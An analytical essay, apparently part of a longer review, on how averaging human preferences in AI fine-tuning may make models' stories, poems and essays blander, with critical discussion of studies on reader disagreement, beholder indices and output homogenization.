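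Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time, with large weights for very fast choices. If each choice counts as 1 or −1 and is multiplied by its weight, the average over all readers is the mean strength of preference. This works even if every reader is anonymous and chooses only once. The method can estimate the boundary b from the fastest responses, so b doesn't have to be known in advance. If the model is right and there are enough readers, distortion falls to 1, meaning nothing is lost.

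They tested the method on simulated choices and on 13,793 real ones, in which 98 people chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared each estimate with the average of the participants' individual preferences, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. With 5,000 choices, the response-time method reached about 0.998. Standard Bradley–Terry fitting leveled off at 0.993 to 0.994, so there was little room to improve on it with these data.

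The method would be harder to apply to stories. It assumes that all readers have the same boundary, meaning that they are equally cautious. Most of the time spent comparing two stories is reading time, which varies with the reader and the length of the text. Echenique and colleagues describe an adjustment for time spent taking in the options, but a paid worker who skims both stories and clicks immediately would still appear to have a strong preference.

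Asking people what they would pay is another way to measure strength of preference, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) shows that this can matter even with a single reader. Suppose one model is better at ghost stories and another is better at limericks. The reader's choices on each prompt can show this, but not which model the reader would rather have, because that depends on how much more the reader cares about ghost stories than about limericks. Statements of willingness to pay can show which model the reader prefers overall.

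### One story or several

Every result so far about the middle assumes that all readers receive the same story. A model can write many stories, but the usual training objective gives no extra reward for writing different ones for different camps. If the model writes story y with probability π(y), and that story earns reward r(y), the expected reward is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all stories, so a mix of two stories never scores higher than the better of the two.

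As with works A and B earlier, readers may do better choosing between two different stories than between two compromises. For the ghost stories, this is true even when p is 2, which makes the middle the best single choice. If each reader keeps the story they like better, one gentle and one terrifying story give everyone zero, the highest possible value, while two mildly spooky stories give everyone −1.

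But someone has to match the stories to the readers. If the model picks one of the two extreme stories at random, a reader gets zero half the time and −4 the other half, for an average of −2. With p at 2, that is worse than always getting the mild story.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, study a model that does the matching itself, using information about the user. Their simplest example has two equal groups and two responses, and each group values its own response at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed mix of the responses has a mean value of ½, while a model that can tell the groups apart reaches 1 by giving each group its own response. Their method learns from one comparison per person and meets the limit of Gölz and colleagues within every group at once, even when the groups overlap. If the members of a group share a favorite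 response and tuning can reach it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

They tested their method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, grouped by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. They turned the ratings into simulated choices, trained on those, and measured the results with ratings they had held back. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mix of coffees was worth, on average, 1.08 times what their method delivered, 1.12 times what serving the coffees at random delivered, and 1.28 times what Nash learning on the whole population delivered. Learning a single answer for everyone therefore served that group worse than choosing at random. It did raise the average for the population as a whole, but lowered it for several of the groups.

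## How far readers of creative work disagree

Readers may split evenly between two stories because they form opposed camps, because their many different tastes happen to balance on that pair, or because they choose at random. The explanation that averaging favors inoffensive work depends on lasting differences in taste, because only then does a single score deprive readers of something they would have enjoyed. If the split comes from careless clicking, it reflects no differences in taste that a better way of combining votes could recover.

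### Telling taste from noise

The simplest way to tell lasting disagreement from random answers is to ask the same people again. Someone who really prefers one of two stories will usually still prefer it a week later, while someone who clicked at random will switch half the time. The correlation between a person's earlier and later ratings therefore limits how closely two people's ratings can be expected to match. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how dominant a face looked had a correlation of 0.62 with their own earlier ratings but only 0.37 with other people's. Most of that gap comes from lasting differences between people.

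Agreement between readers alone doesn't show whether they have stable but opposing tastes or rate at random. Suppose ten readers form two equal camps that rank a set of stories in exactly opposite orders. Of the 45 possible pairs of readers, 20 share a camp and have a correlation of 1, and 25 come from different camps and have a correlation of −1, so the average is −0.11. Ten readers who rated at random would have a similar average, about zero. Having everyone rate the stories again a week later would distinguish the two cases, because only the random ratings would change.

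The psychologist Hönekopp used repeat ratings in 2006 to work out how much of the variation in ratings comes from each source. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, explain the method and apply it to paintings. *Shared taste* is the variation that arises because everyone tends to rate some works above others. *Private taste* is the variation that depends on who is rating which work, and that persists when the same person rates the same work again. What changes from one session to the next is mostly error. The *beholder index* compares the two kinds of taste:

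private taste / (private taste + shared taste)

It is zero if everyone has the same taste and 1 if people have no taste in common.

Leder and colleagues had 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces from 1 to 7, then rate them all again a week later. About half of the women followed their own taste, with these results:

| Source of variation | Abstract paintings | Faces |
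|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Some people rating everything higher | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Beholder index | 0.74 | 0.36 |

(Small differences between sessions make up the rest.) For paintings, private taste mattered about three times as much as shared taste. Error was only slightly larger than for faces, so carelessness can't explain why people agreed so much less about the paintings.

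The index depends on which works people see. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports that Hönekopp found about half of the stable variation in ratings of faces was shared, but that this share changed considerably with how varied the faces were. Leder and colleagues deliberately chose varied paintings. Readers would have less to agree about in a pool of similar stories from one language model, so the index would probably be higher.

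The other women had to guess what people in general would like. For faces, their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with those of the women who followed their own taste, but for paintings the correlation was 0.64. The beholder index for paintings fell only to 0.68. A developer who tells labelers to set their own taste aside may therefore gain little, at least with abstract art, because people don't seem to know what others like.

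### How a reliable average can hide private taste

*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared how much people agree in their taste for different kinds of image. Agreement, on a measure based on correlations between pairs of people, was 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for art, according to *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022). Each person's own judgments were about equally consistent in all four categories.

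*Beautiful nature* (2018), the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' summary of this research, adds that people agreed most about faces even when they had to press keys rapidly to keep a picture on the screen. Agreement of 8% doesn't support its claim that one person's favorite artwork was likely to be another's least favorite. Agreement that low means that knowing one person's favorite hardly helps predict another's, whereas if their tastes were opposed, it would help predict what the other person dislikes.

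An average rating can be very reliable even when individuals agree little. In the Vienna experiment, two women's ratings of the paintings had a correlation of only about 0.2, but each group's average rating had a reliability of 0.92. This is because averaging cancels private taste along with error. Private taste had a variance of 1.34, but it contributes only 1.34/47, or about 0.03, to the variance of an average over 47 people, compared with 0.46 for shared taste. A developer would see a score that a new group of raters would reproduce, and might conclude that people mostly agree.

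The women gave the paintings an average rating of 3.18. If tastes follow bell curves, the best of 100 paintings is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. By this rough calculation, a typical viewer shown the painting with the widest appeal would rate it about 4.9, when they would have given their own favorite about 6.5.

This loss alone doesn't make the winning work bland. If every painting divides viewers in the same way, comparisons can rank the paintings in the same order as ratings do, and compromise works gain no advantage.

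### Sad stories

Readers of fiction seem to differ in this way about at least one feature. *Different routes to liking* combines three experiments in which 270 Dutch speakers, mostly students, each read two to four literary short stories. They rated how good each story was and how well 11 adjectives described it. The researchers grouped the adjectives into interest, sadness, suspense, amusement and beauty, then estimated how each reader's liking changed with each quality.

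Every reader tended to like a story more if they found it more interesting or more beautiful. Some readers liked sadder stories more and others liked them less, and sadness had no clear effect on average. Most readers liked a story more if they found it suspenseful or amusing, but some liked it less.

Sadness here is like strangeness in the earlier two-feature example. A reward model trained on these readers' average ratings would learn to favor interesting, beautiful stories but would learn little about sadness, even though some of the readers care a good deal about it.

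The individual estimates are rough because each person read few stories and rated each one only once. Readers also judged the sadness for themselves, so two people could differ in whether they found a story sad as well as in whether they liked sad stories. Reading experience doesn't seem to explain the differences, since neither reading habits nor the ability to recognize authors' names predicted which qualities a reader responded to.

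### Two reader profiles

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue that expertise does matter, and that studies of AI fiction conflict because they recruit different kinds of reader. They pooled five datasets containing 1,471 stories and the judgments of 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, range of vocabulary, changes of mood and how predictable the text was to a language model.

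Researchers trained a separate statistical model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader had rated higher, and recorded how much each feature of the stories contributed to the predictions. They then sorted the readers into two groups by how similar these contributions were. For one group, mostly lay readers, the features that mattered most were sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. For the other, mostly critics and writers, they were variety of themes, rhythm, rhetorical devices and emotional tone.

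The design can't show whether the apparent split into two groups comes from readers' expertise or from the stories they read. All 78 lay readers came from two of the five datasets, all 13 critics and writers came from two others, and the ten literature students, who fell into both groups, came from the fifth. No critic judged the same stories as a lay reader. A feature can help to predict someone's choices only if it varies among the stories that person read, so different sets of stories could produce different profiles even if everyone had the same taste.

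The datasets also differed in the human writing that the AI texts were compared with. In one lay dataset, the AI texts won 58% of the time against synopses by ordinary writers. In the two expert datasets, they won 2% of the time against stories from *The New Yorker* and 13% against synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron. Lay readers might also have preferred the human texts in those two datasets.

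Different profiles also don't imply opposed tastes, because a profile shows how much each feature matters to a reader, not whether the reader likes it. Someone who loves long sentences and someone who hates them could have identical profiles. Marco and colleagues infer likes and dislikes from the kinds of text each group tended to favor. The researcher also chooses how many groups the sorting method returns. Marco and colleagues chose two after standard checks, while Mallon, Redies and Hayn-Leichsenring (2014), in *Beauty in abstract paintings*, divided their viewers into seven.

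### Trained and general readers of the same passages

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, avoided this problem by giving both kinds of reader the same passages. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing. The writers and three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 authors, from Virginia Woolf to Han Kang. People and chatbots got the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen.

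The 28 writers were then the trained readers, though they never judged their own work. The general readers were another 516 people with college degrees, recruited online. Each reader saw a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style.

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with *kappa*:

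κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is how often two readers make the same choice, and P_e is how often they would do so by chance, given how many votes each option gets overall. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When votes split evenly overall, a kappa of 0.08 means two readers agree 54% of the time, and a kappa of 0.41 means they agree about 70% of the time.

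In a second experiment, they trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table gives the results for both experiments.

| AI passages and question | Trained readers choosing AI | Trained readers' kappa | General readers choosing AI | General readers' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, writing quality | 27% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted, style | 29% | 0.58 | 51% | 0.10 |
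| Trained on the author, writing quality | 58% | 0.67 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Trained on the author, style | 74% | 0.54 | 80% | 0.26 |

(The percentages for prompted passages are conversions from odds ratios. In this analysis, the odds ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, so the reported ratio of 0.13 for trained readers means that they chose the human passage almost three times as often as the AI one, not eight times.)

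When the AI was only prompted, trained readers mostly chose the human passages as better written, while a modest majority of general readers' votes went to the AI passages. A reward model's scores for such prose would therefore depend on which group of readers the developer hired.

General readers also disagreed among themselves. With two options, kappa reflects how much the vote varies between pairs of passages. A kappa of 0.08 with 57% of votes going to the AI implies a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so the AI's share would be between 43% and 71% in most pairs. The vote was also close in a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, where 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI's writing.

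Both groups liked the AI's writing more after it was trained on one author's books. Trained readers now preferred it to the human writing on both quality and style. They also agreed more about quality than before, even though their overall votes were more evenly split, because they were fairly consistent about which AI passages were better than the human ones. They agreed slightly less about style.

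Trained readers' preferences seem to have changed partly because the passages lost clichés and other signs of machine writing. Detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated, but only 3% of those from models trained on an author. Trained readers were much less likely to choose prompted passages that the software rated as more machine-like, but general readers were not.

The trained readers disliked the signs of machine writing and the other readers tolerated them, so the two groups' tastes don't seem to be opposed. Removing those signs could please the trained readers without displeasing the others much. This favors the rival account, since averaging ratings gives a developer no reason to keep such a fault. However, the trained readers had written the human passages themselves, and may have preferred them partly because their classmates and colleagues wrote in a way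 they had learned to admire.

The experiment also can't show whether readers prefer distinctive prose to neutral prose, because both passages in every pair were attempts at the same distinctive style.

### Twenty-five ratings of each response

A developer can't tell from only a few judgments of a work whether it divides readers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected enough judgments to tell in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 50 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, with 15 responses to each, and had 25 people rate every response from 1 to 5. They also collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses, in which people could express a strong or weak preference.

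Disagreement was measured by the *entropy* of the ratings, which is zero when everyone gives the same rating and reaches its maximum of 2.32 bits when ratings are spread evenly over the five options. Ratings were nearly unanimous for some responses and spread across the whole scale for others, so works seem to differ in how much they divide readers.

However, entropy can't identify polarizing works, which some people love and others hate. If half of the raters give a response 1 and half give it 5, its entropy is exactly 1 bit, the same as if half give it 3 and half give it 4. A response with ratings spread evenly over the scale has a higher entropy than either. Variance would easily distinguish the first two cases, since it is 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

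Jiang and colleagues then compared people's average ratings with scores from six reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. The language models' scores depended on how predictable each response was. The scores from all three groups followed the human average less closely both where people disagreed more and among responses of similar quality. The comparisons between pairs showed the same pattern.

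Some of this drop probably has an arithmetic cause. Ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 must average 3, so responses with very high entropy have similar averages, which leaves little variation for any score to track. Their averages are also less precise. With 25 raters, the standard error is about 0.28 points when ratings are spread evenly, compared with 0.10 when half are 4 and half are 5. The smallest group Jiang and colleagues examined, the 2% of responses with the highest entropy, had only 15 responses.

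If the rest of the drop reflects a real weakness, it complicates the averaging account, which assumes that reward models learn readers' average judgment. They would learn it worst for divisive works, which are the ones the account is about. But a lower correlation doesn't show whether divisive responses were scored too low or too high, and only scores that were too low would add to the pressure toward compromise.

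### When a forced choice creates a conflict

Asking readers to choose between two works can also make them look more opposed than they are. Suppose three readers would be happy with both the shipwreck story and the lighthouse story. If each must choose one, they may split two to one, which will be recorded as a disagreement.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, let people accept as many responses as they liked. Twenty Malaysian participants judged AI responses to questions about matters such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged each of 107 questions, marking each of three responses as acceptable or not. In 70% of these judgments, a participant accepted more than one response. For 79% of the questions, at least two responses had the approval of a majority. The third response was the single winner for only 14 questions, yet a majority accepted it for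 73. (Responses tied for first place on 44 questions, so the number of wins depends partly on how Chua and colleagues broke ties.)

The 79% is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each participant had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had at least two responses approved by a majority. The figure therefore mostly reflects how willing participants were to accept responses, not agreement about which ones to accept. The point about forced choices still holds because it depends only on that willingness. Someone who accepts two responses but must pick one will appear to have rejected the other.

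The questions were about values and practical problems rather than fiction, but readers can presumably enjoy more than one story too. Some of the close votes on writing quality may therefore come from people who would have been content with either passage, and a single score does them little harm.

Asking readers only whether a work is acceptable has the opposite fault, because it hides enthusiasm. In the earlier example of four works, suppose that readers accept anything they rate 5 or higher. Everyone accepts the compromise M and its weaker version W, but only half accept A, which they rate 10. W therefore ranks above A, although comparisons had placed A higher. A developer who switched from choices to acceptability ratings would remove some false conflicts but favor compromise works even more.

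### Camps, private taste or inattention

The kappa of 0.08 among general readers could reflect any mixture of taste and noise, because Chakrabarty and colleagues do not describe having readers judge the same passages twice. To guard against inattention, they required readers to explain each choice in two or three sentences, and they excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations. The style results also limit how many choices could have been random. When the models had trained on an author's books, general readers chose the AI passage 80% of the time. At most about 40% of those choices could have been random, because half of the random choices would have gone to human passages, which received only 20% of the votes. The 57% result for prompted writing allows for much more randomness, including from careful readers who had no preference.

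There is little sign that readers split into two large camps. The clearest difference between groups was over the prompted passages, which one group disliked and the other tolerated. The two profiles in Marco and colleagues' analysis may come from the choice of stories. Private taste is the most likely main source of lasting disagreement, judging by the repeat ratings of pictures and the divided response to sad stories, but none of these studies of writing measured how much of the disagreement would last. An experimenter could find out by having the same people rate the same 30 stories twice, some weeks apart, and correlating the ratings of every pair of readers. Two camps would produce one cluster of high correlations and another of low or negative ones, whereas private taste would produce a single cluster a little above zero.

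The averaging account doesn't require readers to split into two opposed camps, because private tastes cancel out in an average too, as they did with the paintings. If readers have many different tastes, a distinctive story is also more likely to appeal to only a minority, and the averaging account is strongest in that case.

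## What preference tuning does to stories, poems and images

If averaging readers' judgments makes fiction inoffensive, readers should disagree less about a model's stories after preference tuning. Researchers have mostly measured other things, such as how similar a model's outputs are to one another or how easily another language model can predict each one.

Neither repetitiveness nor predictability reliably measures how much readers disagree. Suppose a base model writes the shipwreck story half the time and the lighthouse story the other half. The shipwreck ratings, five 9s and five 2s, have a variance of 12.25 and the lighthouse ratings have none, so the average variance is about 6.1. If tuning makes the model write only one of these stories, its output becomes completely repetitive either way, but the average variance falls to zero with the lighthouse story and doubles with the shipwreck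 story. A sentimental poem made of stock phrases is easy to predict, but it may still delight some readers and repel others.

A direct test would have the same people rate stories from one model before and after tuning. It would need to compare stories with similar average ratings, since a base model also writes broken stories that everyone dislikes, and those don't divide readers either. If training follows the Borda score, then among stories that average 6, the tuned model's should get fewer 9s and fewer 2s than the base model's. (Training on true mean ratings wouldn't change the spread among such stories.)

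Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings of each response, enough to show how widely the ratings vary, but they didn't use them to compare stages of training. The evidence on what each stage does comes from comparing texts, so it bears only indirectly on the claim that averaging ratings favors inoffensive work. Krea's remark that many image systems have converged on a few default looks is also about similarity, and viewers may disagree about those looks as much as ever. The remark is also a company's impression rather than a measurement.

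### One model at successive stages

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first detailed comparisons of models before and after preference tuning. A language model with 7 billion parameters was trained to summarize Reddit posts, first by imitating human summaries and then with a reward model fitted to people's choices. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The reward-trained version's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the earlier version's, and its summaries of different posts were slightly more alike.

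To test whether the scores themselves caused this, the researchers also had the imitation version write 16 summaries of each post, without further training, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Across different posts, these summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the imitation version's ordinary output. This suggests that the training process was a cause. But picking the best of 16 is a weak form of selection, since it can't make any summary more than 16 times as likely as before. Stronger selection for the same scores might also have made the summaries less varied.

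Raising β made summaries of the same post even more alike, although it should have kept the trained model closer to the more varied imitation version. The exact solution for the tuned model does not predict this. These results favor the rival account, in which optimization narrows output regardless of what readers like. But summaries leave little room for taste, and Kirk and colleagues saw no clear difference in variety when models followed general instructions. They suspect their measures work poorly on longer answers.

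Nik Khah and Bahreini studied stories from two families of open models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. At each stage of training, the model wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. The researchers then recorded the probability that a base model from the other family gave each token based on the preceding text. The *surprise* of a token is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower average surprise means a more predictable story.

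| Stage at which the model wrote the stories | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, average surprise per token | 1.915 | 2.105 |
| After imitating example answers | 9.2% lower | 24.9% lower |
| After direct preference optimization | 7.0% lower | 24.0% lower |
| After further training on tasks with checkable answers | 7.7% lower | no such stage |

For Zephyr, the probability of a typical token rose from about 12% to 21%, and for OLMo-2 from about 15% to 18%.

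All of the drop came during imitation training, before the models had learned from anyone's preferences. The stories then became very slightly less predictable during preference training. Neither averaging nor typicality bias can directly explain the drop, just as neither can directly explain the early loss of variety in Tulu's poems. Typicality bias would also be expected to cause a further drop during preference training.

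A defender of either explanation could answer that a model trained to imitate a preference-tuned model also picks up the effects of that tuning on its prose. For instance, the instruction-following models that Kirk and colleagues tested had learned from example answers by an OpenAI model that had itself gone through preference tuning.

Preference training changed the stories in a way that measurements with an outside model did not show. Nik Khah and Bahreini also measured how surprising each story was to the fully trained model in the same family, then subtracted how surprising it was to that family's base model. For OLMo-2, this difference was 0.43 for the base model's stories, −0.12 after imitation training and −0.57 after preference training. Preference training seems to have strengthened a house style that is easier for the family's trained model to predict, but no easier for other models.

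### Tuned models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, so a model that has learned from tuning to write predictably might also reward predictable writing in the next model. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in two model families by having every version judge 200 pairs of stories from the other family. When they asked which story was better, no trained version's estimated preference for the more predictable story was as much as one percentage point higher than its base model's. This is little sign that training made these models favor predictable stories more, though with only ten prompts, the study can't rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

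When they asked which story was more *creative*, both base models reliably picked a story over the same words in random order, but none of the trained versions did. One version of Zephyr picked the scrambled words 87% of the time. Its training may have led it to treat unusual text as creative, whether or not the text makes sense. A reward from such a judge would push a writer toward nonsense rather than caution.

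A predictable story isn't necessarily a worse one. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to get less predictable stories from Zephyr by making it sample words more freely. The stories became much less predictable, but in one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, hasn't existed for centuries. The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Some of the pairs differed naturally in predictability. Tuned stories are probably easier for an outside reader to predict partly because they are more coherent.

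### Less conflict and more even movement

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to blandness. They collected 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from a free self-publishing site. They cut each story at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and had four successive versions of the 32-billion-parameter open model OLMo write the rest. A classifier then labeled the main emotion of each sentence. For the *New Yorker* stories, the shares were roughly as follows.

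| Main emotion of the sentence | Human endings | Base model | Final tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model's continuations had more than twice as much conflict as the human ones, and tuning reduced it to below the human level. Li and colleagues write that tuning left each share further from the human level than it had been in the base model, but their figures don't support this. Conflict was 27 points above the human level before tuning and 12.5 points below it afterward.

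The correction matters because the paper uses the claim to answer an obvious objection, that tuning does what a good editor does when cutting melodrama. Its stronger answer is that *New Yorker* stories have all been professionally edited, yet the tuned model's style ended up about twice as far from theirs as the base model's was. The tuned model also wrote much the same way whichever kind of story it was continuing. Conflict and surprise together accounted for 41% of sentences in the human *New Yorker* endings, 27% in the workshop stories and 23% in the self-published ones. In the tuned model's versions, all three figures were between about 17% and 20%.

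OLMo may be an extreme case. Li and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on the *New Yorker* stories, and found that tuning reduced conflict and surprise by 22 to 33 percentage points. But the base versions started so high that the tuned ones still had 33% to 39%, not far below the human 41%. Tuning reduced emotional intensity in all four model families, but only OLMo's prose became much flatter than the magazine's.

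Two more measurements do show an effect of preference training itself. One is how evenly the text moves between subjects. Human writers stay on a subject for a few sentences and then switch, so the change in meaning from one sentence to the next varies in size. The standard deviation of these changes divided by their average is 0.105 for the *New Yorker* endings, 0.096 for the base model, 0.089 after imitation training and 0.081 after preference training. The tuned model's text moves about as far in meaning overall as human writing does, but in more even steps.

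In this model, at least, preference training also made stories considerably more alike. The base model's style varied six times as much across stories as the human writers' did, which suggests that it was close to uncontrolled. Imitation training brought the variation to 0.84 of the human level, and preference training cut it to 0.49. When the model continued the same opening five times, variation among the continuations fell to 0.83 of the base model's level after imitation training and to about 0.4 after preference training, so preference training caused most of the drop.

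It is harder to say why the continuations became milder. A score that averaged the Dutch readers' tastes would reward suspense but ignore sadness, because the readers disagreed about sadness. The share of sad sentences in OLMo's continuations held fairly steady after imitation training, as expected if opposing tastes cancel out. But conflict and surprise, which are close to suspense, fell, and averaging these readers' tastes wouldn't cause that. The comparison is loose because OLMo learned from different judgments, but the fall in conflict fits better with either a shared liking for calm prose or deliberate training toward neutrality.

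Li and colleagues do not identify a cause, and they did not ask readers whether the continuations felt flat. Part of the change between the base model and the imitation stage may also come from the prompts, since the base model received only the opening of the story while the tuned versions received an instruction to continue it.

### Tidy endings

*CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared the protagonists of 200 human stories from a Reddit forum with those of 4,400 stories by eight language models. A language model wrote a prompt from each human story so that the two sets would match in theme, and another classified the protagonists using eight distinctions from literary theory. Most human writers left their protagonist's story unresolved, whereas most of the models' stories resolved it. The models' protagonists were also more likely to change during the story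 and to stand for an idea, as in a tale with a moral.

An open ending probably pleases some readers and annoys others, so the averaging account would predict tidy endings. But the comparison includes no base models, and a model that has learned to complete tasks may tend to resolve its stories for that reason. A prompt that summarizes a human story may also omit that its ending is open. The tendency isn't rigid, since whether a protagonist's story reached a resolution was among the traits that varied most when the researchers reran a prompt. Larger and smaller models wrote similar kinds of characters, although none of the eight models is recent.

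*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that emotional arcs and types of opening also narrow. This happened even with training methods meant to preserve diversity, which developers usually evaluate by measuring variety in wording or overall meaning. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that training exploits and amplifies slight preferences hidden in the reward. This is the same mechanism as in the rival account, where strong optimization enlarges a small lead. The diagnosis doesn't explain where the slight preferences came from, and averaging ratings could be one source.

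### Light, lighthouses and Elara

Some of the repetition is too specific for readers' taste to explain. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026), 16 open models wrote 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other words and phrases were common in only one family of models. Google's Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, and no other model used it in more than 2%. The Ministral models, from the French company Mistral, began one poem in six with "in twilight's hush".

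Form also affected how much vocabulary poems on the same subject shared, with haiku sharing the most with each other and couplets the least.

The models can rhyme far more words than they tend to use. Even the model weakest at rhyming rhymed nearly 3,800 different words, yet the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. The small size of the human collection, 1,442 poems, somewhat inflates this gap, because most pairs in a small collection occur only once and the top 1% can't cover much.

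If training had selected these words because most readers like them, different companies' models should have converged on the same ones. They did for "light", but Google's raters probably had no special liking for "plea". Arbitrary habits like this support the explanation that training reinforces whatever a model already did slightly more often. However, Matthews and Hamilton tested only tuned models, so their poems can't show at what stage the habits formed.

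In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) traced one such habit to training data. They collected 20,000 stories by asking small current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write or tell a story, with no further instructions. A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories and the word "keeper" in 48%. The name Elias appeared in 26.5% and was about 900 times as frequent per word as in contemporary published novels. At least one of 11 words, including these three and Mara, Elara, clockmaker and librarian, appeared in 88% of the stories.

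Only the Allen Institute publishes its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno searched that data. The 11 words were rare in the web text from the first stage of training. Later stages included 78,958 stories, many of them fan fiction or adult material, and about 3,000 of the stories contained at least one of the words.

| Later stage of training | Stories | Share containing any of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
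| Imitating example answers | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Direct preference optimization | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The share rises at the stages that involve preferences or rewards, but this doesn't establish that preferences led the model to write about lighthouses, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. Direct preference optimization learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. If Elias was just as common in the rejected ones, the choices didn't favor him. The data are public, so a simple count of the rejected answers would settle this.

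Hamilton and Mimno suggest another possibility, that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sexual content and so toward the safest stories in their training data. If so, the lighthouse keeper is a product of company policy. This would also explain why such a small fraction of the training stories had so much influence, since models were trained to avoid the most common kinds.

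Whatever makes some names common in models' stories, telling the models to avoid those names doesn't restore variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) covers 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average, as if the model were choosing from about 14 equally common names. When told to avoid a list of overused names, the models overused other names instead, many of them invented.

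Banning the name Elara makes another name common, so the repetition seems to come from how the models choose names, not just from a shared preference for Elara. Changing the procedure can reduce it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had the model leave blanks for the names and then propose several sets of names, while a program tracked usage and favored the less used ones. The chance of a match fell to 0.4%.

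### Essays that take no side

Outside fiction, the closest equivalent to inoffensiveness is not taking a position. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote alone, and 55 could use a chatbot, GPT-4o mini, however they liked. About half of the 55 let it write a large part of the essay. Another language model judged which essays stayed neutral, and the share was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people who wrote alone.

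The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with them as everyone else was with theirs.

The researchers assigned access to the chatbot at random, but people chose how much to use it. Those with no strong view about money may have been more willing to let it write for them, and their essays would have been neutral anyway. The result also covers only one question and one model. If the effect is real, the most likely cause is training the model not to take sides, though a reward averaged over people who disagree about money would also favor neutrality.

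A second experiment shows that chatbots don't always hedge. Abdulhai and colleagues had three chatbots revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The chatbots moved the essays in a common direction, toward supporting the cars rather than neutrality. They also made the language more emotional, with 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones.

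### How alike is too alike?

Jiang and colleagues measured how similar models' answers are by having 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They turned each answer into an embedding and compared pairs on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues called this effect an "Artificial Hivemind". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

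Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests set too low a baseline. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a language and usually a length, so they will score well above 0.2 even if their ideas have nothing in common. They examined pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8.

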